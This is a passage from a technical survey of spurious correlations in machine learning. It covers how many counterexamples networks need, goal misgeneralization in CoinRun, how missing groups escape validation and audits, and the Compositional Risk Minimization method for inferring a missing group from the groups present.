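The first counterexamples help the most, although there is no jump at zero. Going from none to 1% adds 6 points in one column and 13 in the other, while going from 25% to 50% adds only 5 or 6. The calculation assumes unlimited training data, so the 1% proportion is known precisely. In a real dataset, 1% might be a handful of unusual photographs, which a network could memorize.

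The flattening at the bottom of the table fits Pan and colleagues' main finding, that training data doesn't need to be fully balanced. They calculated the average accuracy over the four groups for 117,649 mixtures, with both separabilities set to 2. Full balance gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%. They then trained real networks on 343 mixtures for each of four datasets, three of images and one of online comments. Many unbalanced mixtures did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better.

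By the same formula, however, training data with 25% counterexamples gives an average accuracy of 91% but only 87% on the minority groups. The finding is encouraging for someone deciding how many more counterexamples to collect, but it doesn't cover training data with none, because each of the 343 mixtures contained all four groups, with background and label disagreeing in at least an eighth of each class.

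Their equations can also show which group to add to first, and it is not always the one that would bring the data closer to balance. In one test on a version of Waterbirds, repeating images from the rare groups until all groups were the same size gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%. Repeating images to reach the mixture calculated from the equations gave 54.1%.

### Adding counterexamples to images

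Lee and colleagues used the combined images of digits and photographs to test the effect of adding counterexamples to training data that had none. They made the photograph the core feature and trained networks on data with different "mix ratios". At a ratio of 0, the digit and the photograph always matched. At a ratio of 1, the training data had the same distribution as the test data, where digits and photographs were paired independently, so about half the images were counterexamples.

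At a ratio of 0, standard training, Group DRO and *Just Train Twice* got no more than 50% of the test images right. A network that read the digit perfectly and ignored the photograph would score 50%, because it would get all the matching images right and all the others wrong. Guessing would give about the same score, but reliance on the digit is more likely, given what Shah and colleagues found with the same kind of images. As the ratio rose, the three methods caught up with the one that Lee and colleagues propose, which uses unlabeled test images and had scored over 75% without any counterexamples.

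Lee and colleagues also asked how many labeled examples it would take to repair a classifier trained on Waterbirds without counterexamples. Using between 4 and 128 labeled images, they either added that many minority images to the training set and trained in the standard way, or fitted a new last layer to a balanced set of that size. Retraining the last layer made much better use of the labels, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about last layers. Still, neither approach did as well with 128 labels as their own method did with four.

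### Adding counterexamples to text

Researchers can control the share of counterexamples more precisely in text because they can generate sentences from templates. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning Which Features Matter* to study RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They built 20 classification tasks, each pairing a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains the word "the". In the ambiguous training data, every sentence has either both features or neither.

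Each test sentence has one feature but not the other, so the model's answers show which rule it has learned. The researchers scored each model from −1 (always followed the surface feature) to 1 (always followed the linguistic feature). They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. With 10,000 training sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100 counterexamples.

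They also varied the amount of pretraining, by training their own versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words. They compared these with the public version, which had learned from about 30 billion words. The more text a model had learned from, the fewer counterexamples it needed:

| Words in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
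| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway at 0% |

Without counterexamples, only the public version relied on the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still often relied on the surface feature instead. It usually ignored whether the word "the" was present, even when that predicted the label perfectly.

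The extra pretraining text mostly changed which of the available features a model used, rather than which it could recognise. When Warstadt and colleagues trained the models on unambiguous tasks with a single feature, most did almost perfectly, including many with little pretraining. The exceptions were two of the four linguistic features, which models with less than 100 million words of pretraining handled poorly. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that still more pretraining might produce a more consistent preference for linguistic rules.

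The number of counterexamples also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but readily used capitalisation. In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised titles, the public version needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences to learn the linguistic rule reliably. The versions pretrained on 100 million and one billion words needed 100, and the version pretrained on one million words never learned it.

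*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) instead removed counterexamples from a real dataset, the MultiNLI collection of sentence pairs. Pairs that share many words usually have the label "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, so a model can learn to count shared words. A separate test set called HANS tests for this with pairs like "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", where the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

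Pretrained models did better on HANS than models without pretraining, which scored about 50%. Among the pretrained models, the smaller version of BERT scored 62.5% and the larger version of RoBERTa scored 77.1%. The training data contains 727 pairs, only 0.2% of the 393,000, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first and the label is not "entailment". Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models had learned from these pairs, so the higher scores may not show that pretraining taught them to reason about sentences instead of counting words.

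To test this, they sorted all the pairs without entailment by how many words they shared and removed those with the most overlap first. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. The 6.4% appears to be a share of the whole training set, or about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. Pairs with slightly less overlap apparently also worked as counterexamples, so the boundary of the missing group is less sharp here than in Waterbirds.

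Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from a few counterexamples but doesn't let it extrapolate to a pattern it has never encountered. This seems to conflict with Warstadt and colleagues' finding that the public version of RoBERTa sometimes chose the linguistic rule with no counterexamples at all. The difficulty of the tasks probably explains the difference. Recognising whether a verb ends in "-ing" takes a single grammatical fact, whereas deciding whether one sentence implies another takes grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining before they prefer such complex features.

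The number of counterexamples needed also depends on how hard they are to learn from. In a second comparison, Tu and colleagues had models decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Of the 364,000 training pairs, 247 use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. No pretrained model scored above 43% on a test set of such pairs, which are longer and grammatically more complex than those in HANS. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to about 90% on the Quora pairs.

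Counterexamples also take longer to have an effect during training. BERT's accuracy on ordinary test pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who stopped after three passes, which is common practice, would get much less benefit from the counterexamples.

### A coin that is always in the same place

The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour.

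Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at collecting it, and raising that percentage helped further.

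Success rates for this game are easy to misread, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a more direct check, in which making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward. The agent had therefore probably been hitting the coin by accident.

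That paper also found that the counterexamples don't have to cover every position. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. It seems to have been enough that the coin wasn't always at the end.

### Abrupt or gradual

When the labels are clean, one counterexample is enough to distinguish the bird world from the background world, so the first counterexample abruptly changes what can be proved from the data. What a network learns usually changes more gradually. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell as they removed more pairs, and the Gaussian model has no threshold. Warstadt and colleagues describe a "phase transition" from the surface rule to the linguistic one, but they tested only four shares of counterexamples, with the nonzero shares about threefold apart. Their results show that the change happens within roughly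 a threefold increase, but they are also consistent with a smooth rise over that range.

The share of counterexamples needed to change which feature a network learns varies widely. Ten counterexamples in 10,000 sentences were enough for RoBERTa on one task, and counterexamples in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun. But Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the linear feature even though it was wrong for 5% of the examples.

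Langosco and colleagues found another slow case in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at finding the cheese in other parts of the maze but kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

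## How would anyone notice that a group is missing?

Developers usually check a classifier on held-out validation data. If they pick these examples at random from the same collection as the training data, the same groups will be missing. A network that uses only the background then gets every validation image right when the correlation is complete, and so does a network that follows the AND rule when only the waterbirds on land are missing.

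Validation accuracy can barely reveal the problem even when a few counterexamples remain. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to detect breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. They chose the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network got 99.0% of the 200 validation images right. On a test set with equal numbers from all four combinations of hospital and tissue type, it got only 55.3% right overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

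The validation set contained two images from each of the two minority groups. The reported accuracies imply that the network made two validation errors, both in the same minority group. Without the four minority images, it would have scored 100%.

### Choosing settings and when to stop

Developers also use validation data to choose a method's settings and decide when to stop training. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why average validation accuracy is a bad guide to these choices. First, a network that exploits a correlation does well on validation data with the same correlation, so developers tend to select that network. Second, networks learn the easy pattern first and must partly unlearn it. In a training run on Waterbirds, accuracy on the majority groups fell for a while as accuracy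 on the minority groups rose.

Suppose counterexamples make up 5% of the validation data. If accuracy rises by 20 points on them and falls by two points on everything else, the average falls by 0.9 points. A developer who stops training at the highest validation accuracy would therefore reject the better network. Without counterexamples in the validation data, the average would fall by two points.

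Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure this loss with a ratio called the price of unawareness. They divide the best worst-group test accuracy from any setting tried by the worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the highest validation accuracy. A ratio of 1 means no loss. The two results for *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds, 86.7% and 62.5%, give a ratio of about 1.4. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose settings by validation accuracy in their own Waterbirds comparison, three remedies did no better on the worst group than standard training.

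Yang and colleagues found that developers without group labels can do much better if they select models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class the model handles worst. Across their 12 datasets, models selected this way averaged 2.4 points lower in worst-group accuracy than an ideal choice based on the test groups themselves, while models selected by overall accuracy averaged 10.2 points lower. On the six datasets in their main comparison, the gaps were 1.8 and 15.0 points.

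The rule doesn't need group labels, but it needs counterexamples in the validation data. On the evenly split Waterbirds validation set, the background rule gets only 50% of each class right and looks bad. Under complete correlation, where each class appears on only one background, it scores 100% on both classes, as does the bird rule. If only waterbirds on land are missing, the AND rule also scores 100% on both. So the small average drop in performance on the benchmark doesn't guarantee a small drop on data with these gaps.

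### Validation data that contain the missing group

Published evaluations often tune methods using group labels that a developer whose data is missing a group wouldn't have. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) chooses its settings using group labels in the validation set, and notes that all the methods it compares against do the same. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that the performance of other methods on the CelebA portraits fell substantially when they had no such labels for deciding when to stop training. Many of the methods that try to infer groups did worse than standard training.

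Validation data help more if they contain a group that is missing from the training data. A developer could train a hundred networks and keep the one that happens to do best on that group. Counterexamples would then have determined which network the developer used, even though none were in the training set.

In NICO++, the validation data can include groups that are missing from the training data. Each of the dataset's 360 groups combines a class of object with a context such as grass or water. Yang and colleagues removed the smallest groups from the training data but kept their images for validation and testing. Mahajan and colleagues noticed that this leaked information about the missing groups, so they removed those groups from the validation data as well.

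The leak seems to have made little difference here. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 35.3% with and without it, and Group DRO scored 33.7% with it and 36.7% without it. However, a handful of test images could have changed these results. Some methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in every run, which is impossible for a group with the intended 50 test images, so the worst groups must have been smaller.

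Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, built a benchmark without this leak. The task is to recognise the shape of a coloured object in photographs of a robotic arm holding it. Every shape and every colour occurs in training, but some combinations appear only in the test data. Most of the existing methods they tried did no better than standard training.

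### Counting the cells

If someone has recorded the attribute, the most direct check is to count the examples with each combination of label and attribute. A missing group has a count of zero. A single summary number can hide the gap, though it is more convenient when there are hundreds of combinations.

Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation with normalised mutual information. For an attribute $A$ and a label $Y$, it is

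$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}, \qquad I(A;Y) = H(A)+H(Y)-H(A,Y).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label.

Take 100 images with 25 landbirds on land, 25 landbirds on water, 50 waterbirds on water and no waterbirds on land:

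1. Half the images show each kind of bird, so $H(Y) = 1$ bit.
2. A quarter have a land background, so $H(A) = 0.811$ bits.
3. The three groups with any images have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, so $H(A,Y) = 1.5$ bits.
4. The mutual information is $1 + 0.811 - 1.5 = 0.311$ bits, and the normalised value is $0.622/1.811 = 0.34$.

If all the landbirds were on land instead, all three entropies would be 1 bit and the normalised value would be 1. This maximum occurs only when attribute values and labels correspond one to one.

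Lower values don't show whether a group is missing:

| Data | Empty groups | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| **NICO++** | Some of 360 | 0.04 |
| **The 100 images above** | 1 of 4 | 0.34 |
| **Original Waterbirds** | None | 0.67 |
| **Waterbirds without waterbirds on land** | 1 of 4 | 0.76 |
| **Two equal classes, 99.9% agreement** | None | 0.99 |
| **Waterbirds without counterexamples** | 2 of 4 | 1 |

The normalised value can be below 1 even when the correlation is complete, if the attribute has more values than the label. Suppose 50 landbirds are on land, 25 waterbirds are on lakes and 25 are on the sea. The background predicts every label, but the normalised value is 0.8, because the label doesn't determine whether a waterbird is on a lake or the sea. Comparing $I(A;Y)$ with $H(Y)$ avoids this problem, since the two are equal whenever the attribute predicts the label without exception.

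Other coverage scores have a similar weakness. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) proposes an "Inclusivity" score for face datasets. For each attribute, such as age or race, it divides the number of categories present by the number that should be present. A perfect score requires every category, but not every combination. Waterbirds without counterexamples would score 1.0, because both kinds of bird and both backgrounds occur. Applying the same ratio to combinations of bird and background would give 0.5, because only two of the four occur.

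An auditor also needs to know which cells should contain examples. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) compares datasets of faces with census figures. In its CelebA sample, people aged 60 to 69 make up 6% of the men but, after rounding, 0% of the women, while the census share for that age range is 8%. The comparison shows that the dataset has very few or no women in this age range, even though they exist in the population.

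*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that labels can be missing more often for some groups than for others. If photographers recorded the background less often for waterbirds on land, the count for that group could be zero even though the dataset contained such images. A careful audit would count the unlabeled examples separately and inspect some of them.

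*The Gold in Bias* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether the data cover the situations a model must handle, and warns that a model may not generalise even if internal measures look adequate. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit should also state how missing cases limit its conclusions. For example, an auditor of a bird classifier could report high accuracy on three groups and state that there is no evidence about waterbirds on land.

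### When nobody recorded the attribute

Datasets often have no column recording which group each example belongs to, so an auditor can't find a missing group by counting. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes this problem in medical imaging, where records may lack patients' demographic details, identify the scanner inconsistently or contain no notes on image quality. An auditor then can't tell from the records whether, for example, all the images of a disease came from one machine.

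The problem has no general solution without some assumption about which groups matter. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) notes that for any imperfect classifier, some division of the examples into groups gives a worst-group accuracy of zero, because the classifier's mistakes can be put in a group of their own. Auditors therefore have to look for groups with some practical meaning.

The simplest way is to collect or create a few examples of the suspected missing group. For the bird classifier, someone could photograph waterbirds on land or paste them onto land backgrounds. Detecting a serious failure takes far fewer images than correcting it. A network that misclassifies half of such images has only about a one in 1,000 chance of classifying ten independent ones correctly. But if it misclassifies a fifth of them, the chance is about 11%, so ten correct answers would not rule out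 a smaller problem. This check also depends on someone thinking to test the background.

Automatic edits can suggest which features a network might be wrongly relying on. A program changes an image as little as possible until the network's answer changes, and a person looks at what the program altered. Delzer and Bender give an example from a network trained to recognise smiles in portraits with a watermark. The program changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without changing the mouth. This method doesn't require examples of the missing group, but it does require a good image generator. A generator that had only learned from waterbirds on water might change the bird and the background together, and then a person couldn't tell which of the two had changed the network's answer.

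Attribution maps show how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. If the map highlights the water in a picture of a gull, the network is probably using the water. But the map for one image can look reassuring even when the network relies on a spurious attribute in other images, so researchers have tried clustering the maps from a whole dataset.

Delzer and Bender found that this clustering worked well only when the spurious attribute was simple, such as the brightness of a plain background. It produced no usable groups when the label was hair colour and the attribute was gender. In one version of the microscope images, the clusters reflected a black bar across some pictures rather than the colour difference between the hospitals. These datasets had about ten images in each minority group. If a minority group has no images, clustering can't reveal it, although a single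 map can still show that the network is using the background.

Another approach uses a model's mistakes in place of the missing attribute labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues train a simple classifier on features that a network learned without labels, then compare its predictions with the true labels. They assume that the simple classifier mostly picks up the spurious attribute. As with *Just Train Twice*, there are no useful mistakes when the attribute and the label are completely correlated. The table of predictions and labels would look the same whether the classifier had learned the background or the bird.

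Finally, developers can train several networks that fit the data equally well and compare their predictions on images from other sources. If one network classifies a gull on a beach as a waterbird and another classifies it as a landbird, the training data probably didn't determine which feature to use. Deliberately training networks to disagree makes such differences easier to find. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks can share a bias. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, for example, all four image networks relied on the digit, so comparing them would not have revealed the bias.

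## When can a missing group be inferred from the groups that are present?

Suppose a developer finds that waterbirds on land are missing and can't photograph any. The other three groups may contain enough information to replace them. Waterbirds on water show what waterbirds look like, while landbirds on land and on water show how the background changes an image. If the background has the same effect on images of both kinds of bird, the developer can work out what waterbirds on land should look like. Mahajan and colleagues based a training method on this assumption, called Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), proved when it works and tested it on six datasets.

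### Adding up energies

CRM assumes that the images in each group follow an additive energy distribution. For an image $x$ of a bird of kind $y$ on background $a$, this means

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\exp\big(-E_{\text{bird}}(x, y) - E_{\text{back}}(x, a)\big).$$

An energy measures how badly an image fits a description. For example, $E_{\text{bird}}(x, \text{waterbird})$ is low if the image contains something that looks like a waterbird, and $E_{\text{back}}(x, \text{land})$ is low if the background looks like land. An image is likely to come from a group only if it fits both of the group's descriptions. $Z(y,a)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

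The two energy functions can be almost anything, so the distributions can be very complicated. The formula rules out only a third energy that depends on the bird and the background jointly. Zivich and colleagues made a similar assumption when they used a regression with no interaction term to fill an empty cell.

Under this assumption, the three groups in the training data determine the fourth:

$$\log p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) = \log p(x \mid \text{waterbird, water}) + \log p(x \mid \text{landbird, land}) - \log p(x \mid \text{landbird, water}) + \text{constant}.$$

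The energies for landbird and water cancel, leaving those for waterbird and land. The result combines logarithms of probabilities, one of them with a minus sign, so it isn't a mixture of the training groups and can describe images that would be very rare in any such mixture. Group DRO can protect only against mixtures of the training groups.

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four round clouds of points, centred on $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The first coordinate represents the bird, with −1 for waterbirds, and the second represents the background, with −1 for land. The last cloud, waterbirds on land, is missing from training. The best possible bird classifier for the three training clouds gets only about 46% of the missing cloud right, because it treats those points as outliers from the other clouds. The formula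 recovers the fourth cloud exactly. The resulting classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate and is right about 84% of the time on all four clouds.

### Turning the energies into a classifier

Modeling photographs directly with this formula would be very difficult, because $Z(y,a)$ is a sum over every possible image. CRM avoids the problem by training a classifier to predict the bird and the background together:

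1. A network computes four energies for each image, one for each kind of bird and one for each background.
2. Each group's score is minus the sum of its two energies, plus the logarithm of the group's share of the training data, minus an adjustable number $B(y,a)$ called the bias.
3. Standard training adjusts the network and the biases so that the scores predict each training image's group.
4. A pass through the training images then gives a new bias $B^{\star}(y,a)$ for every group, including the missing one.
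5. When the classifier is in use, equal shares replace the training shares. The program converts the scores into probabilities and adds up the two groups that contain waterbirds.

The last step matters because the missing group's training share is zero, which would give it a probability of zero for every image. Suppose a photograph of a gull on a beach has energies of 1 for waterbird, 4 for landbird, 1 for land and 3 for water, and that all the biases are equal. These numbers are invented, but the training shares are those of Waterbirds without the 56 waterbirds on land:

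| Group | Sum of energies | Training share | Probability with training shares | Probability with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Landbird on land** | 5 | 73.8% | 54.7% | 4.2% |
| **Landbird on water** | 7 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| **Waterbird on land** | 2 | 0% | 0% | 83.9% |
| **Waterbird on water** | 4 | 22.3% | 44.9% | 11.4% |

The network has recognised both the waterbird and the land, but with the training shares the answer is still "landbird". With equal shares, the probability of a waterbird is about 95%.

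The biases are harder to deal with. A group's bias stands in for $\log Z(y,a)$, and training can't fit it for a group with no images. CRM therefore calculates it from the $n$ training images:

$$B^{\star}(y,a) = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(-E_{\text{bird}}(x_i,y) - E_{\text{back}}(x_i,a)\big)}{\sum_{(y',a')} p(y',a')\exp\big(-E_{\text{bird}}(x_i,y') - E_{\text{back}}(x_i,a') - B(y',a')\big)}.$$

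The sum in the denominator runs over the training groups, and $p(y',a')$ is a group's training share. If the learned energies and biases are correct, this denominator is the density of image $x_i$ in the training data. Dividing by it corrects for some images being more common in training than others, so the average estimates the sum over all possible images. This is a form of importance weighting, which normally fails when part of the target distribution is missing. It works here because the theory assumes that every image has at least a tiny probability in every group, so the training distribution covers every possible image even with a group missing. With a limited number of photographs, the estimate could depend heavily on the few that look most like waterbirds on land.

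### Which groups the others determine

Whether the training groups determine a missing one depends only on which groups are present. To check, we can write each group as a list of four numbers, where the first two encode the bird and the last two encode the background. The bird pair is $[1,0]$ for a waterbird and $[0,1]$ for a landbird, and the background pair is $[1,0]$ for water and $[0,1]$ for land. A waterbird on land is therefore $[1,0,0,1]$.

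The discrete affine hull of the training groups contains every valid group whose list is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1. The weights can be negative. With a single missing group, the other three give

$$\underbrace{[1,0,1,0]}_{\text{waterbird, water}} + \underbrace{[0,1,0,1]}_{\text{landbird, land}} - \underbrace{[0,1,1,0]}_{\text{landbird, water}} = \underbrace{[1,0,0,1]}_{\text{waterbird, land}}.$$

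The weights are 1, 1 and −1, the same as in the formula for the logarithms. Similar sums recover any of the four groups from the other three.

Under complete correlation, only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are available. With weights $t$ and $1-t$, they give

$$t\,[1,0,1,0] + (1-t)\,[0,1,0,1] = [t,\,1-t,\,t,\,1-t].$$

A valid group has one 1 and one 0 in each pair, so $t$ must be 0 or 1. Those values return the two groups already present. To get a waterbird on land, $t$ would have to be 1 in the first pair and 0 in the second.

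A network can fit both majority groups perfectly and still be wrong about waterbirds on land. If we add any function $\alpha(x)$ to its waterbird energy and subtract the same function from its water energy, the sum for waterbirds on water stays the same. Landbirds on land aren't affected either, so the network still fits the training data. But the sum for waterbirds on land changes by $\alpha(x)$, so the network's distribution over images of that group could be almost anything. Labeling the backgrounds doesn't help, because the background labels always match the bird labels in the training data.

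Mahajan and colleagues prove both a guarantee inside the hull and a limit outside it. CRM's probabilities for each group are exactly right if these conditions hold:

- The images in every group follow an additive energy distribution and look the same in training and in use.
- Every group that occurs in use lies in the discrete affine hull of the training groups.
- The trained classifier gives the correct probabilities of the training groups for every possible image.
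- The developer knows each group's share of the images in use.

A model with correct probabilities can still misclassify examples, as in the cloud example, where accuracy is 84%. When a missing group lies outside the hull, there are always additive models that fit the training groups perfectly but get that group wrong.

### Larger tables

The hull is simple to find for two attributes with any number of values. In the table of labels and attributes, any two filled cells that share a row or a column are linked. The linked cells form clusters, and the hull contains every cell where a row used by a cluster crosses a column used by the same cluster. Three filled cells in a two-by-two table form one cluster, which covers the whole table. If only the two majority groups are present, each forms its own cluster and covers only itself, because they share neither a row nor a column.

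In the version of ColorMNIST with five digit classes and five colours, each of the five filled cells is its own cluster, and none of the 20 empty cells lies in the hull. Showing one digit class in all five colours would fill four more cells and join the clusters into one. The hull would then cover the remaining 16 cells. In general, with two attributes of $d$ values each, at least $2d-1$ cells must be filled for the hull to cover every cell.

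The rule also fits Roder and Schweighofer's experiment with pictures of dogs. Group DRO beat standard training in the version with a shared background, where the filled cells formed a single cluster, but not in the version where they formed two clusters. This is only suggestive evidence for the rule, because Group DRO doesn't assume that energies add.

More attributes make the savings much larger. With $m$ attributes of $d$ values each, there are $d^m$ groups, but $1 + m(d-1)$ well-chosen ones are enough. Ten attributes with ten values make ten billion groups, and 91 of them could cover the rest. If the training groups are drawn at random, with every group equally likely, then

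$$2cd\,(m + 1 + \ln d)$$

draws are enough with a probability of at least $1 - 1/c$. In this example, about 2,700 draws would give a probability of at least 90%.

That result is less reassuring for spurious correlations, because the process that produces them tends to leave out the groups that would link the clusters, rather than random ones.

### Results with one group removed

Mahajan and colleagues included CRM in their tests with one group removed at a time, using networks that had already been pretrained on other data. These are CRM's worst-group accuracies, in percent:

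| Dataset | All groups present | One group removed, average | One group removed, lowest | Average without the recalculated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 86.0 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 55.7 |
| **CelebA** | 89.0 | 81.8 | 73.3 | 58.9 |
| **MetaShift** | 74.7 | 73.4 | 70.0 | 58.7 |
| **MultiNLI** | 74.7 | 58.7 | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| **CivilComments** | 70.0 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 52.4 |
| **NICO++** | not available | 40.3 | not applicable | 31.0 |

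(MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the spurious attribute. NICO++ already lacks 23 of its 360 groups, so nobody removed any more.)

When waterbirds on land were missing from the training data, CRM scored 83.7%, only 2.3 points lower than with all four groups. Standard training scored 38.3% in the same test.

CRM's lead over the best alternative varies widely between datasets. On Waterbirds, it beat supervised logit adjustment by only 1.4 points, about as much as results vary between training runs. The CelebA result is much more convincing, because CRM beat the next best method, Group DRO, by 14 points. The lead grew to 29 points on a version of CelebA with four spurious attributes and 32 groups, where CRM scored 63.2%. In that test, CRM gave each attribute its own energy, while the other methods treated the four as one attribute with 16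 values.

The NICO++ result shows that a group can lie in the hull and still be hard to classify. If every class and context occurs in training, a table of 60 classes and six contexts can't split into separate clusters unless at least 64 cells are empty. NICO++ has only 23 missing groups, so the hull covers them all. But CRM scored just 40.3%, with a standard error of 4.3 points, and the next best method scored 37.3%.

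The last column of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its effect. Here, CRM ran without the recalculated bias but still added its energies and gave every group an equal share at test time. It scored 55.7% on Waterbirds, 23 points lower than the full method and well below the logit adjustment methods. Making the missing group possible again is therefore not enough if its score has an arbitrary offset.

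Equal shares also matter for worst-group accuracy, although they can lower average accuracy. In another ablation, the researchers replaced them with the groups' actual proportions in the test set. On CelebA, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1%.

### What additivity rules out

CRM excludes the AND rule, which answers "waterbird" only for a waterbird on water, by assuming that evidence about the bird means the same thing on every background. For a given background $a$,

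$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{waterbird}, a)}{p(x \mid \text{landbird}, a)} = E_{\text{bird}}(x, \text{landbird}) - E_{\text{bird}}(x, \text{waterbird}) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant can depend on the background, but the difference between the energies is the same on every background, so the images on water determine it for land as well. To follow the AND rule, a model would need an additional energy that cancels the evidence for a waterbird when the background is land. No training image shows what that energy should be, and CRM sets it to zero.

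This assumption is about what the label means as well as what the images look like. If a hospital's label really meant "treated collapsed lung", CRM would be wrong to infer a group of untreated patients with that label.

A trained network is also less constrained than the formula suggests, because each energy is a function of the whole image. The bird energy could respond to a gull only when water is visible. Such a network would fit all three training groups perfectly and still add its energies, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land. The theorem excludes this network by requiring correct probabilities for every possible image, including those of waterbirds on land.

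In the cloud example, the clouds overlap, so a large enough training set contains points from every region. Photographs of different groups hardly overlap, so the training images may provide very little information about how the network should classify a gull on grass. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes the same point about world models, which predict how an environment changes in response to actions. Models that make the same predictions on all the training combinations can still differ on new ones. CRM's good scores must therefore depend partly on the network's inductive bias, including what it learned in pretraining.

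### When the energies might not add

Additivity is especially plausible for Waterbirds, because the researchers pasted the same kinds of birds onto both backgrounds. Mahajan and colleagues note that the assumption holds when different attributes control different sets of pixels, which is nearly true of these images. CelebA is a harder test because its portraits are ordinary photographs. The strong result there suggests that the assumption can also be useful for images that aren't composites.

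The additive formula can fail when a bird's appearance depends on its background. In real photographs, waterbirds on water are often swimming, with their legs hidden, while waterbirds on land are standing. If every waterbird in the training images were swimming, the formula would produce something like a gull swimming on grass. The landbird images couldn't correct this, because they show what land looks like but not how a gull stands on it.

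Chest drains are a more serious example, because the drain may have partly re-expanded the lung by the time of the X-ray. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a drain, the formula would predict that untreated patients' lungs look like those of treated patients. A classifier might still detect the larger collapses, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

Language could be difficult for a similar reason, since a word like "never" changes the meaning of the words around it. On MultiNLI, where negation is the spurious attribute, CRM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 31.0% to 72.7% depending on which group was missing. This fits the idea that negation and meaning don't combine additively. But the lowest score came from removing one of the three large groups, so the loss of data may also explain that score.

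CRM also needs an attribute label for every training image, which Mahajan and colleagues call a key limitation. They suggest combining it with methods that infer the labels. If only one group is missing, a model's mistakes on the remaining counterexamples might reveal the attribute, but errors in the inferred labels could assign images to the missing group. For example, a few landbirds on land with the wrong label would become the only examples of "waterbirds on land".

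### Do networks learn features that add?

Later research has mostly examined whether a network's features are additive, which is related to but different from what CRM assumes. An image's features, or embedding, are additive if they are the sum of one list of numbers for the bird and another for the background.

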